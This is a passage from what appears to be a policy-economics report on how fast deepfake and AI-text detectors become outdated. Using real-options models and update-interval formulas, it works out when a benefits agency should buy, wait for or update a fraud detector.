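Some defenses lose effectiveness steadily, and for these the rate of decline is more useful than a count of failures for estimating how long they will stay useful. RINE's detection rate on images from X fell by roughly 14 percentage points a year. It started at about 75%, so a linear projection would have put it below 50% after about 21 months.

The text detectors that failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had no such slope. A yearly rate describes how often such sudden failures happen on average, but it can't be used to predict which release will cause one.

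An average over time can hide the difference entirely. Pendlebury and colleagues summarize a classifier's performance with the area under time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are its scores in N equally spaced tests, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_N₋₁ + f_N)/2] ÷ (N − 1).

Two detectors with the same AUT can give the agency different amounts of warning before they fail. If one catches 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% of deepfakes in tests three months apart, and the other catches 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%, both have an AUT of 60% and both fall below the 50% floor at the fourth test. The first detector's decline shows at the second test, which gives the agency six months to look for a replacement. The second detector shows no decline until the fourth test, when it already misses 90% of deepfakes.

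AUT is still useful for choosing between detectors. In the malware tests, a deep-learning classifier had the highest two-year AUT, 0.64 against DREBIN's 0.58, although DREBIN did better for the first few months, so the best product on the day of purchase may not be the best over a two-year contract. But the agency needs the individual scores as well as the average.

A gradual decline may consist of many sudden failures. If a detector misses nearly everything from each new generator, its overall detection rate will still fall slowly as people adopt those generators one by one. This may explain part of the difference between the image results, which combine whatever people posted on X, and the text results, which cover each model separately. An organization that tracks only its overall detection rate could miss these sudden failures.

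Decay can also be mild. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested five detectors on 33 image generators, 14 of which came out after December 2024. The results imply that the best detector, FOX, had an average AUROC of 0.98 on the 19 older generators and 0.93 on the newer ones. DINO-MAC, which was trained on the same data, fell from 0.96 to 0.86, so a detector's design affects how well it works on newer generators. However, some of the older generators may have been represented in the data used to tune the detectors.

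### How estimates can mislead

A detector can seem to have aged when the test has only become harder. When Nakajima and Mizuno used a simpler rewriting prompt and fewer abstracts, even detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on did worse, and the weakest caught only 36.6% of that version's rewrites. Someone who tested an old detector on that material and saw it catch 35% of the rewrites might have blamed its age.

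Running a freshly trained detector on the same material can show whether an older detector has become outdated. With the simpler prompt, a fresh detector caught 95.1% of GPT-5's rewrites, while one trained on past versions caught 7.9%. The rewrites were still detectable, so the low score reflects a weakness in the older detector. An agency that cannot train its own detector could ask the vendor to run the comparison, or test a newer product alongside the old one.

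A generator's release date can also be confounded with how well the training data covers it. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) built detectors that mark the AI-written passages in texts written partly by people and partly by models. One detector's F1 score rose by 0.11 for each year later a generator came out. The researchers reject the interpretation that newer models are easier to detect, because the oldest generators in the test were mostly small open models with few examples in the training data, while the newest were leading commercial models with many. The detector scored about 0.48 on the smallest models and 0.83 on the commercial ones. A second detector showed no significant trend with release date.

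The same confusion can make a defense seem more durable than it is. For each of three developers, Tolstykh and colleagues trained a detector without text from that developer's models and then tested it on such text. The F1 score never fell by more than about 0.01, but the training data still included text from other developers' models of the same period. Although the result is good evidence that the detector can handle unfamiliar models from that period, it is weak evidence that the detector can handle the next generation.

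An estimate for one product may not apply to another. In *LLMTrace*, the difficulty of each generator for one detector correlated only moderately with its difficulty for the other (rank correlation 0.40). Text length also matters. One detector found 84% of AI-written passages in texts of up to 200 words but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. Its detection rate would therefore fall if submissions became longer, even if nobody used a new model.

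Historical tests leave out changes attackers make in response to a defense after it is deployed, so they overestimate how long the defense will stay useful wherever attackers have a reason to adapt and a way to learn from rejections. The agency can get some idea of this effect before deployment by asking testers to alter fakes until they evade the detector.

Once the detector is running, the agency can compare how well it catches fraudsters' fakes with how well it catches new ones the agency makes using the same generators. If the detector catches the agency's fakes but misses the fraudsters', the fraudsters have probably adapted to it. The agency should count those failures separately, because they depend on how long the detector has been in use and how much an attacker gains by defeating it.

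### Whether general AI progress predicts a defense's life

General measures of AI progress are tempting substitutes for this work because they are public and frequently updated. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the trend may have accelerated since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

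METR's time horizon trend is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons were much less certain. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

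Even a perfectly measured trend in time horizons would be a poor guide to how long a detector will work. Time horizons measure the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete, but a detector fails when a model's output no longer has the patterns the detector learned. A model can become much better at programming while its prose stays recognizable, or change its vocabulary without becoming more capable.

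The text-detection record fits this explanation. Detection collapsed most sharply on Muse-Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to run on a user's own device and that was not among the most powerful models of its time. The detector frozen at Qwen2.5 still worked almost two years later, despite rapid progress, and newer models were not consistently harder for Pangram to detect.

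Text from more capable models isn't clearly harder to detect. Tolstykh and colleagues compared their two detectors' scores with the generators' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model gives the better answer. Both detectors did slightly better on higher-rated models, although those models were also the best represented in the detectors' training data.

General AI progress may be more useful for predicting when better defenses will appear. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models' accuracy at recognizing AI-written text closely followed a general index of AI capability. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has reason to expect a better substitute for a specialized text detector soon, even if no new text generator defeats the detector. Progress could also bring more frequent model releases, but an organization can count those directly.

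## Deciding whether to build now or wait

A tailored defense is worth building now if it will prevent enough harm to justify its cost before it becomes obsolete. A detector expected to last two years has to prevent five to seven times as much harm a year as a permanent one that costs the same. Most of this difference arises because the detector has less time to earn back its cost. The rest comes from the value of waiting, which depends mainly on whether the agency could still build later.

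### When the future is known

Let X be the harm a defense prevents in a year minus the cost of running it, and let I be the sunk cost of building it. Benefits further in the future count for less, both because of the yearly discount rate r and because the defense may have become obsolete by then. With a constant obsolescence rate h, the total expected benefit is X/(r + h). The agency should build if

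X/(r + h) > I.

Suppose the benefits agency's detector, which costs $50,000 a month to run and saves $1,000 per catch, catches 90 of the 100 deepfakes that arrive each month. X is then $480,000 a year. Suppose also that buying the detector, connecting it and training staff costs $600,000. With a discount rate of 10% and an obsolescence rate of 50% a year, the detector is worth $480,000/0.6, or $800,000, so the agency should buy it.

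The same rule can be written as X > (r + h)I. The agency needs at least $360,000 a year from the detector, $60,000 for tying up the money and $300,000 for the risk that the detector becomes useless. For a permanent detector, $60,000 a year would be enough.

### When harm may grow or shrink

Fraud against the agency may grow or fade, so waiting can be worthwhile even when the simple rule favors buying. In the standard model, called geometric Brownian motion, the harm X grows at an average rate m with volatility s. With m = 0.02 and s = 0.20, harm grows by 2% a year on average, but in a typical year it ends up about 20% above or below that trend.

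Growth makes a working detector more valuable, raising its expected benefit to X/(r + h − m). For the agency, this is $480,000/0.58, or about $828,000, so buying now would gain about $228,000 after the purchase cost.

Now suppose the agency plans to buy when X first reaches some higher level Y. On that day it would gain Y/(r + h − m) − I. But the day may be far off or never come, so the agency has to discount the gain. In this model, a dollar received when X first reaches Y is worth (X/Y)ᵇ today. The exponent b is the positive number for which Xᵇ grows, on average, exactly as fast as the discount rate. Since Xᵇ grows at an average rate of ½s²b(b − 1) + mb, b is the positive root of

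½s²b(b − 1) + mb − r = 0.

The plan is therefore worth

(X/Y)ᵇ × [Y/(r + h − m) − I].

Raising Y makes the eventual gain larger but puts it off. To find the best level, differentiate with respect to Y and set the result to zero, which gives

Y/(r + h − m) = b[Y/(r + h − m) − I].

Solving for Y gives the level of yearly avoided harm at which the agency should build:

X* = [b/(b − 1)] (r + h − m) I.

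Building now beats waiting only when the expected benefit is more than b/(b − 1) times the cost. This factor is called the waiting premium. For the agency, the equation for b reduces to 0.02b² = 0.10, so b is about 2.24 and the premium is about 1.81. The agency should wait until the detector would save about $630,000 a year, which is 1.05 times its cost.

At $480,000 a year, the plan to wait is worth about $265,000, against $228,000 for buying now, a difference of only 6% of the purchase cost. An agency close to the threshold therefore loses little by choosing wrongly, and it shouldn't spend long refining the calculation.

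### When the chance to build can expire

So far the agency could wait as long as it liked and still buy a detector with a full expected life of two years. But a new generator might make the detector useless before the agency buys it. If that happens at the same rate h, the gain from waiting has to be discounted at r + h, and the equation for b becomes

½s²b(b − 1) + mb − (r + h) = 0.

For the agency, b rises to about 5.48 and the waiting premium falls to 1.22. The threshold is now about $426,000, so the agency should buy at once.

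| Case | Waiting premium | Build when X reaches | For a $600,000 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defense | 1.81 | 0.145 I | $87,000 a year |
| Two-year expected life, chance to build survives | 1.81 | 1.05 I | $630,000 a year |
| Two-year expected life, chance to build can expire | 1.22 | 0.71 I | $426,000 a year |

The premium is lower when the chance to build can expire, because waiting then uses up part of the time in which the detector would have worked. If the chance doesn't expire, waiting postpones the detector's two years of use without shortening them.

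A short life raises the threshold by shrinking the payoff. It does not raise the waiting premium in either case. The premium is 1.81 for both the permanent defense and the two-year defense where the chance to build survives, but the yearly return needed to break even is 8% of the cost for the first and 58% for the second.

More uncertainty about future harm would strengthen the case for waiting. If volatility doubled to 40%, the premium would be 2.80 if the chance to build survives and 1.47 if it can expire. But uncertainty about the obsolescence rate itself usually matters more. The data on text detectors were compatible with anything from 0.08 to 2 failures a year, and over that range the threshold changes more than ninefold:

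| Obsolescence rate | Threshold if the chance survives | Threshold if it can expire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 a year | 0.29 I | 0.24 I |
| 0.63 a year | 1.28 I | 0.85 I |
| 2.0 a year | 3.76 I | 2.30 I |

An agency with limited time should therefore work on its estimate of the detector's life before worrying about the waiting premium.

### Which case applies

Balter, Huisman and Kort derived both thresholds for a company whose product may suddenly become obsolete in *Effects of creative destruction on the size and timing of an investment* (2022). The company keeps its chance to invest if its own launch prompts outsiders to start developing a replacement, which they associate with revolutionary products such as the first smartphone. It can lose that chance if outsiders are already working on the replacement, as with each later generation of smartphones.

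Fraudsters start adapting to a detector only when it is deployed, so their adaptation resembles the case in which the chance to build survives waiting. New generators arrive whether or not the detector is deployed, so they resemble the case in which the chance can expire. Adaptation by fraudsters also resembles that second case if other organizations already use the same detector.

Balter and colleagues also let the company choose the size of its investment. Each extra unit of capacity lowers the price of everything the company sells, and the best size is 1/[η(b + 1)], where η measures how quickly the price falls. With the agency's numbers, the best size is about half as large if the chance to invest can expire as it is if the chance survives, because the company invests earlier, when demand is lower. If the chance survives, a higher obsolescence rate delays the investment but doesn't change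 its size.

The agency might similarly start with the types of claim that attract the most fraud. Each further type would then add less benefit, and an agency buying early would cover fewer types. The exact halving depends on the model's assumption of a straight-line relationship between capacity and price, which may not hold for fraud.

Balter and colleagues found that companies can lose a great deal by ignoring a product's limited life. The agency would make the same mistake if it treated the detector as permanent. It would buy once X reached $87,000 a year, when the detector would be worth only about $150,000, a quarter of its cost.

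A company that makes detectors also has to consider its competitors. In the model, two companies may invest too early because each wants to enter the market first. A short product life weakens this incentive, but companies that overlook how soon their product will become obsolete can invest far too much too soon. The agency has no market position to protect, so it doesn't need to join such a race.

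The model has no successor product, and demand falls to zero permanently when the chance to invest expires. Fraud, however, continues after a new generator defeats a detector, and the agency may be able to buy a retrained detector or a different product.

Suppose it can always replace a failed detector for the same $600,000. A working detector can then never add more than $600,000 to the agency's position, because the agency could buy one at that price. Below the threshold, a working detector adds

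X/(r + h − m) − cXᵇ,

where b comes from the equation with r + h, and the constant c reflects the possibility that the agency would have bought a detector later anyway. The agency should buy at the point where this amount peaks at exactly I. Solving for that point gives 0.71 I again, even if the detector's life starts only at deployment.

The higher threshold of 1.05 I therefore applies only if buying now uses up the agency's one chance to buy, for example because it has a single grant. An agency that can buy another detector later should use the lower threshold. If part of the first outlay pays for something the next detector can reuse, such as a connection to the claims system, the threshold is lower still.

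### Whether uncertainty always favors waiting

Gryglewicz, Huisman and Kort (2008), in *Finite project life and uncertainty effects on investment*, found that more uncertainty can make it worth investing in a short-lived project sooner. In one example, a ten-year project costs 10 units. With no uncertainty, the company should invest once revenue reaches 5.52 units a year. As volatility increases to 16%, this threshold falls to 2.65, and then it starts to rise again.

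The result depends on how investors price risk. They demand a higher return on projects whose profits tend to fall when the stock market falls, and more volatility increases that required return. The higher required return makes the project's future revenue less valuable, which raises the trigger, but it also makes an unused chance to invest more costly to hold, which lowers the trigger. A short project has little distant revenue to discount, so the second effect can be larger. At high volatility, the usual advantage of waiting to see what happens grows, and the trigger rises.

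Gryglewicz and colleagues proved that this reversal requires a positive risk premium. With a fixed discount rate or a negative risk premium, more uncertainty always raises the trigger, however short the project's life.

Many public agencies that build defenses would not have a positive risk premium. An agency may discount every project at one fixed rate. In addition, unemployment claims rise in recessions, when stock markets often do badly. If fraud rises with them, a detector of unemployment fraud prevents the most harm in recessions, which would make its risk premium negative.

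Even with a positive premium, the effect on the agency would be small. With the example's risk premium, and assuming the chance to build remains available, the agency's threshold would be 0.725 I with no uncertainty, 0.69 I at a volatility of 5%, and about 0.73 I at 10%. A bank that discounts at market rates might include the effect, but a public agency can usually ignore it.

The agency may also doubt its estimate of how fast harm will grow. In *The Worst Case for Real Options* (2010), Trojanowska and Kort studied an investor who cannot attach probabilities to the possible growth rates and plans for the worst one. Assuming slow growth makes the project worth less, which raises the profit needed to justify investing. It also makes waiting less attractive, because the investor expects less future gain. For a short-lived project, the second effect can outweigh the first, and the investor may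 act sooner.

The same pattern holds for the agency. Suppose it plans for harm to shrink by 3% a year instead of growing by 2%, and can still build later if it waits. The threshold for building a two-year detector then falls from 1.05 I to 0.85 I, while the threshold for a permanent one rises from 0.145 I to 0.176 I.

The longer-run result is less favorable to building. Trojanowska and Kort found that a very cautious investor may never invest, because profits may never reach the level at which they would do so. If harm actually shrank by 3% a year on average, there would be about a 15% chance that it never rose from $480,000 to the agency's new threshold of roughly $512,000.

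The worst case is also different for a public agency. The investor fears paying for a project that earns too little, while the agency might worry more about a surge in fraud when it has no detector. To plan for that surge, the agency would have to assume that harm grows quickly, so the model's pessimistic assumption may be the wrong one for it.

### Waiting for better technology

The models above treat the detector as fixed, but a buyer may reasonably wait for a better or cheaper one. Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1983) that expectations about future innovation strongly influence when companies adopt new technology. A company that seems slow to adopt may be acting sensibly if it expects the technology to improve soon. Weiss reported evidence in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (1994) that such expectations influence buyers.

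Companies sometimes wait many years to adopt a better technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) reports that a much better type of steelmaking furnace became available in 1949, but no major US steel producer adopted it until 1964. The furnace accounted for 12.2% of US steel capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. One explanation is that companies were waiting for the design to improve. But steelmakers could keep using their old furnaces in the meantime, whereas an agency without a detector may have no older defense to use while it waits.

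In *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), Balcer and Lippman modeled a buyer who expects several improvements but does not know when they will come. They concluded that the buyer should adopt the best available version once its current technology has fallen far enough behind. If no improvement arrives for a while, a version the buyer once rejected can become worth buying, because the buyer has less reason to expect a better one soon.

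An agency might be right to reject a detector in January because the vendor has announced a new version for March, and right to buy the same detector in September if the new version still hasn't arrived. This depends on what the delay suggests about when the new version will arrive. But if releases follow a fixed schedule, each month without one brings the next closer, so waiting becomes more attractive.

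Buying early can also teach a company how to use later versions. Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, included this learning in a model of successive innovations and found four distinct strategies. These include buying every version, skipping one to buy the next, and waiting for a new version before buying the old one, according to Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos (2015) in *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty*. An agency that has run one detector may have learned how to set thresholds, investigate flags and collect examples, which would help it run the next one.

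Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos found that when two companies compete, buying every version is always better than skipping versions or buying old ones, though this is not always true for a single company. But they assume that each version keeps working forever, which makes buying early look safer than it is for detectors.

A buyer also gains less by waiting if the system it already has can use later improvements. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company choosing whether to deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. In the model, an installed system captures a share ρ of any later progress. If deploying teaches the company nothing extra, faster progress favors waiting over deploying whenever the chance that the company would want to adopt later is greater than ρ. For example, if that chance is 90%, faster progress strengthens the case for waiting unless the installed system captures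 at least 90% of the progress.

In one of Tewari's examples, waiting is worth 0.014 units. Deploying now is worth −0.098 if the system captures 20% of the expected improvement and 0.358 if it captures 80%. The two choices are worth the same when it captures about 35%. These values are illustrative, not estimates from real companies, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The comparison is still useful for buying a detector, because a subscription that includes every update captures much of the vendor's later progress, while a copy that never changes captures none.

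Waiting makes more sense where better substitutes are already appearing. General-purpose models already match dedicated text detectors on ordinary prose, but nobody has shown that they do so for deepfake video. A buyer of text detection therefore has more reason to wait than an agency facing deepfake video.

### Work aimed at the wrong threat

Someone who builds a defense too early may choose the wrong threat. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. Early work may also use the wrong method or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Later researchers may have tools that make the work easier.

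Ord thought it plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He was writing about risks of human extinction or comparable catastrophe decades away, not fraud detection, and he did not derive the estimate from data. Under the build-or-wait rule, if a defense has only a one-in-ten chance of fitting the threat that arrives, it has to prevent ten times as much harm when it fits as a defense that is certain to fit.

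This argument applies most strongly to defenses against threats that do not exist yet. An agency receiving 100 deepfakes a month knows what kind of fraud it faces, although it doesn't know what the next generator will produce. The developers who patched DNA-screening software also knew what they were defending against, because the design tools already existed.

Ord also gave reasons to do some work early. Early work can improve the direction of later work, build skills, or attract more people and money. Some projects also require steps that must happen in sequence. The agency can connect its claims system to a service that accepts any vendor's detector, collect genuine videos for testing, and train staff to investigate suspicious claims. These preparations are less likely to become useless than a detector built for one generator, and they shorten the delay if the agency later decides to buy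 a detector.

If the agency starts a six-month procurement only after the 100 monthly deepfakes begin to arrive, it will lose $540,000 to fraud that the detector would have caught.

### If next year looks like this one

New generators will probably keep arriving, so the argument for waiting until they stop changing will probably be as strong next year as it is now. An agency that follows it may never build a defense.

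Suppose fraud, prices and the expected life of a new detector stay the same, and the agency can replace each detector that fails. Its choice next year will then be the same as today. It should build now if the annual benefit, X, is greater than the annual financing and replacement costs, (r + h)I, and should not build in either year if X is less. If X is $480,000, each year of waiting avoids $360,000 in costs but gives up $480,000 in benefits, a net loss of $120,000.

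This also limits Ord's argument about nearsightedness. Waiting helps people see a danger more clearly if the danger is getting closer. But if a new generator appears every few months, the agency will be just as uncertain next year about the generator after that. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord similarly argued that people preparing for transformative AI cannot wait for uncertainty about its arrival to disappear, because that is unlikely to happen until it is too late for a careful response. He also advised people planning for a later arrival to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to today's world. The two points are compatible because uncertainty is a reason to avoid narrow investments that need many years to pay off, but not a reason to do nothing.

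For deferral to pay, something relevant has to change:

- **The price may fall.** At the agency's current level of harm, the price of a detector would have to fall by more than 20% a year, or $120,000, to offset the net loss from waiting.
- **A better detector may arrive.** Suppose a detector with an expected life of four years instead of two will be available at the same price. The agency should wait only if it will arrive within about 16 months. If it will take longer, the agency should buy the current detector and replace it when it fails.
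- **Harm may rise.** An agency with little fraud today can wait until fraud reaches the threshold, as long as it can buy a detector quickly when that happens.
- **The form of the threat may become clearer.** Waiting can pay if fraud is moving away from video and the agency will soon know where it is going.
- **A test may show whether the detector works.** This is useful only if the result could change the agency's decision.

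The value of a test depends on what the agency already believes. Hoppe describes a model by Jensen in which a company watches a series of favorable and unfavorable signals and adopts a technology once it is confident enough. Suppose a good detector passes a trial 80% of the time and a bad one 40%. If the agency starts out thinking the detector is equally likely to be good or bad, two passes raise the chance that it is good to 80%.

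Suppose a good detector catches 90 deepfakes a month and a bad one catches 55. Ignoring growth in harm, the good one is worth $800,000 and the bad one $100,000. With an 80% chance that the detector is good, its expected value is $660,000, so buying now would gain $60,000. If a decisive test will be ready in three months, waiting is worth about $156,000 because the agency can avoid buying a bad detector. Even if a new generator could make the detector obsolete during those three months, waiting would be worth about $138,000.

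After that, the agency would have little reason to wait for another test. Jensen's model also shows that a run of good results can mislead a buyer, so more testing can still be useful. But Hoppe, citing work by McCardle, reports that when each test costs money, the best policy includes a point at which to reject the technology as well as a point at which to buy it. An agency that sets neither point can keep testing and put off the decision indefinitely.

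The decision to wait should account for harm to people outside the agency. Three months without a good detector would let through 270 deepfakes that it would have caught, and the agency would lose $270,000 in fraudulent payments. It would save $150,000 by not running the detector, for a net loss of $120,000. The figures for the value of waiting already include the delay in the agency's own benefits, but not losses to people whose identities the fraudsters stole.

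Suppose each fraud also costs the victim $300, and the detector wrongly delays payments to 99 honest claimants a month at a cost of $100 each. Including both would raise X from $480,000 to about $685,000 a year. X would then exceed even the $630,000 threshold for an agency with only one chance to buy.

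## Deciding whether to make small, repeated commitments

Small, repeated investments make sense for a defense that goes out of date, as long as each one pays for itself before the defense is likely to fail. The benefits agency should update its detector about every two months if an update costs $50,000, but not at all if one costs $2 million. Small steps are a poor choice when they cost much more than one large purchase. If a single missed attack could be catastrophic, the organization also can't rely on learning from past attacks what to fix next.

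### Why a small outlay risks less

Suppose the detector saves the agency $40,000 a month after running costs and has an obsolescence rate of 50% a year. If the agency buys the detector outright for $600,000, recovering the money takes 15 months. The chance that a defense with obsolescence rate h fails within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), so the detector has a 46% chance of failing before it has paid for itself. If the agency can start for $50,000 instead, recovering the money takes about five weeks, and the chance of failure before then is 5%.

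The build-or-wait formula requires a high return from a short-lived defense because the full price is at risk from the start. A small first payment removes most of that risk and most of the reason to wait. But a low price is not enough. If a $50,000 fee bought only one month of protection, the agency would lose $10,000 every month.

The agency can afford to pay somewhat more per month for a subscription it can cancel than for an outright purchase. With a 10% discount rate, a subscription of about $84,000 a quarter has the same expected cost as buying the detector for $600,000, if the agency stops paying at the first renewal date after the detector fails. That is $28,000 a month, compared with $25,000 if the purchase price is spread over the detector's expected life of two years. If the agency always notices a failure one quarter late, the most it should pay for the subscription falls to $25,000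 a month, the same as for the purchase.

### How often to update

Let F be the cost of each update. After an update, losses from staleness grow by k a month each month, so t months later the agency is losing kt a month more than it would with a fresh detector. Over an interval of T months, these losses add up to kT²/2. Adding the cost of the update and dividing by T gives

average monthly cost = F/T + kT/2.

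Updating often makes the first term large, and updating rarely makes the second large. Setting the derivative, −F/T² + k/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2F/k).

At that interval, the average cost is √(2Fk) a month, so renewal is worthwhile only if a fresh defense prevents more than that amount of harm a month, after subtracting running costs.

A fresh detector is worth about $57,000 a month to the agency and the public, counting harm to identity-theft victims and honest claimants. Each missed deepfake costs $1,300 in all. If k is $20,000, about 15 more deepfakes get through each month than the month before.

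| Cost of an update | Best interval | Monthly benefit a fresh defense must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.2 months | About $45,000 |
| $2 million | 14 months | About $283,000 |

If each update costs $50,000, the agency gains about $12,000 a month by renewing. If each costs $2 million, it should not renew. Its detector would go from catching 90 deepfakes a month to catching none in about six months, long before the next update was due.

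The losses just before an update are kT a month, which equals √(2Fk). The old version must therefore still have some value when its replacement arrives. If the formula puts the next update after the old version becomes useless, updates cost too much.

Larger organizations can afford more expensive updates. An organization with n times as much fraud gets n times the benefit from a fresh detector, but its break-even figure is only √n times as high. A $2 million update would be worthwhile only for an organization with at least about 25 times the agency's fraud. Small agencies could reach that scale by sharing a vendor that spreads the cost of each update over all its customers.

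The agency doesn't need to find the best interval exactly. Updating every three months instead of every 2.2 would cost only about $2,000 a month more. If its estimate of k is wrong by a factor of four, it will update twice as often or half as often as it should, which raises the average cost by 25%.

A k of $20,000 also implies that the detector ages very quickly. If it declined as fast as RINE did on images from X, only about one more deepfake would get through each month than the month before. The best interval would then be about eight months, and the break-even benefit would be $12,000 a month.

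F should include the work of collecting new fakes, testing the update and resetting the threshold, as well as the computing, which incremental updates keep low. The new version should replace the old one where possible, because false flags can accumulate when an organization keeps adding detectors.

### When failure is sudden

The formula assumes that a detector's performance declines steadily, but the text detectors that failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer did so suddenly, with a single model release. When failures are sudden, updating a detector that still works wastes money. The agency needs to find out when the detector has failed and then repair it.

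Suppose a failed detector catches nothing. The agency and the victims then lose the L = $117,000 a month that a working detector would have saved. With an obsolescence rate of 50% a year, the chance of failure, h, is about 4.2% a month. The expected monthly loss therefore rises by hL, or about $4,900, with each month since the agency last knew that the detector worked.

If the agency updates on a fixed schedule without testing, hL takes the place of k. The best interval is about 4.5 months and the average cost is $22,000 a month. If it can test the detector for C = $5,000, the best interval between tests is

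√(2C/(hL)) ≈ 1.4 months.

Testing first and updating only after a failure costs about $9,100 a month: about $7,000 for testing and the late discovery of failures, and $2,100 for repairs. This is less than half the cost of updating on a schedule.

The agency can do better still if it knows when failures are likely. If six relevant generators come out each year, testing the detector on each one at release costs $2,500 a month and reveals a failure almost immediately. However, this schedule would miss failures caused by fraudsters adapting.

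Each month the vendor takes to deliver a fix also adds about $4,900 to the average monthly cost. A two-month delay, like Pangram's after GPT-5.4, would add about $9,800 a month, more than the combined cost of testing every 1.4 months and paying for repairs. When comparing vendors, the agency should consider how quickly they fixed past failures as well as how accurate their products are.

### What an organization learns by using a defense

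Some information comes only from use, such as how fraudsters will respond and how long staff will need to review each flag. *Clean Energy Investment and Government Policies under Technology Risk* (Ye, Paulson and Khanna, 2018) describes a similar problem in wind power. Turbines disturb the air that reaches the turbines behind them, and engineers have found this effect very hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

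The agency may learn too little from a small trial. If it runs the detector on a tenth of its claims, those claims will include about ten deepfakes a month. It will then need ten months to see 100, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about ten percentage points, and several new generators could appear in that time. Running the detector on every claim would provide the same evidence in one month. The agency should therefore limit its commitment by keeping the trial short, and cover as many claims as it safely can.

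Regular renewal also preserves skills. Ye and colleagues cite a 1984 study of automated manufacturing in which most of the leading users had moved in small steps to build up their own experience. Staff who collect fresh deepfakes every quarter will know where to find them and how to confirm they are fake. If the agency stops collecting them, it may be unable to recover examples from the months it missed.

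The agency can estimate whether keeping this capacity between contracts is worth the money. Suppose it costs $5,000 a month to retain the connection to the claims system and keep collecting samples, while rebuilding the capacity would take six months, during which $540,000 of fraud would get through. Paying $60,000 a year to avoid that delay is worthwhile if the chance of needing a detector again is more than about 11% a year.

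### Letting attacks reveal the weakest point

An organization that can add defenses later may be better off leaving some gaps open at first. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who knows the price of each defense but can only roughly rank the many possible attacks by how much they cost to carry out. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable.

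In one example, a defender protects a $1 million asset against 25 possible attacks and loses $25,000 to each one that succeeds. The cheapest attack has an expected cost to the attacker of $15,000, and each further one costs $1,000 more. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the 11 attacks that cost up to $25,000 are worth trying. A defender who knew the attacker's costs exactly would block those 11 and stop all attacks.

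Böhme and Moore then add uncertainty about the true costs and compare a defender who gets one chance to invest with one who can add defenses after each attack:

| Level of uncertainty | One chance: defenses built | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defenses built at first | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
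| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At the moderate level of 1, the defender with repeated chances suffers more attacks but earns a better return on security spending, 52.8% compared with 31.2%. This defender learns from the attacks which defenses are needed, and so spends less on unnecessary ones. At higher levels, a defender with one chance builds nothing, because too much of the spending would go to the wrong places. A defender who can add more later still finds some protection worthwhile, so the ability to invest again can be a reason to start now.

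Böhme and Moore use British payment cards to show how attackers change targets. After banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card, and losses from those purchases rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing card readers that checked PINs for online transactions. The benefits agency might similarly start with a video detector and add other checks once it sees where fraudsters go next.

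Defenses with large sunk costs are harder to add one at a time. When Böhme and Moore included sunk costs in their model, a defender with repeated chances to invest built more defenses at the start if uncertainty was moderate. Defenders can also pay to reduce their uncertainty before any attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before a product's release. This work reveals more of the defender's weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. The agency's equivalent would be hiring testers to try to get deepfakes past the detector before it goes live.

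### How close reactive defense can come to the best plan

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein et al., 2009) proved that a defender who responds to attacks can do nearly as well as one who knew the whole system in advance. In each round of the paper's model, the defender divides a fixed budget among the routes an attacker could take. Money spent on a route makes it more expensive to use. The attacker sees this division and chooses which routes to use, and the defender then learns what the attacker chose.

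The defender gradually moves money toward the routes that attackers use. If attackers have used a route n times and its attack surface (how hard it is to defend) is w, the route's share of the budget is proportional to

β^(−n/w),

where β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β makes the defender react more strongly. Suppose two routes both have w = 1, β is 0.8, and attackers have used one route three times and the other once. The first gets 61% of the budget and the second 39%. A defender who moved everything to the latest target would leave the other route free to attack.

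The comparison is with the best fixed plan, a division of the budget chosen with full knowledge of the system and never changed. If there are E routes, each with an attack surface of 1, and the defender has a budget B, then after T rounds the attacker's average profit exceeds its profit under the best fixed plan by at most

B√(ln E/(2T)) + B(ln E + 1)/T.

With ten routes, this limit is about 14% of the budget after 100 rounds and under 4% after 1,000. Barth and colleagues proved a similar result for the attacker's return on its spending.

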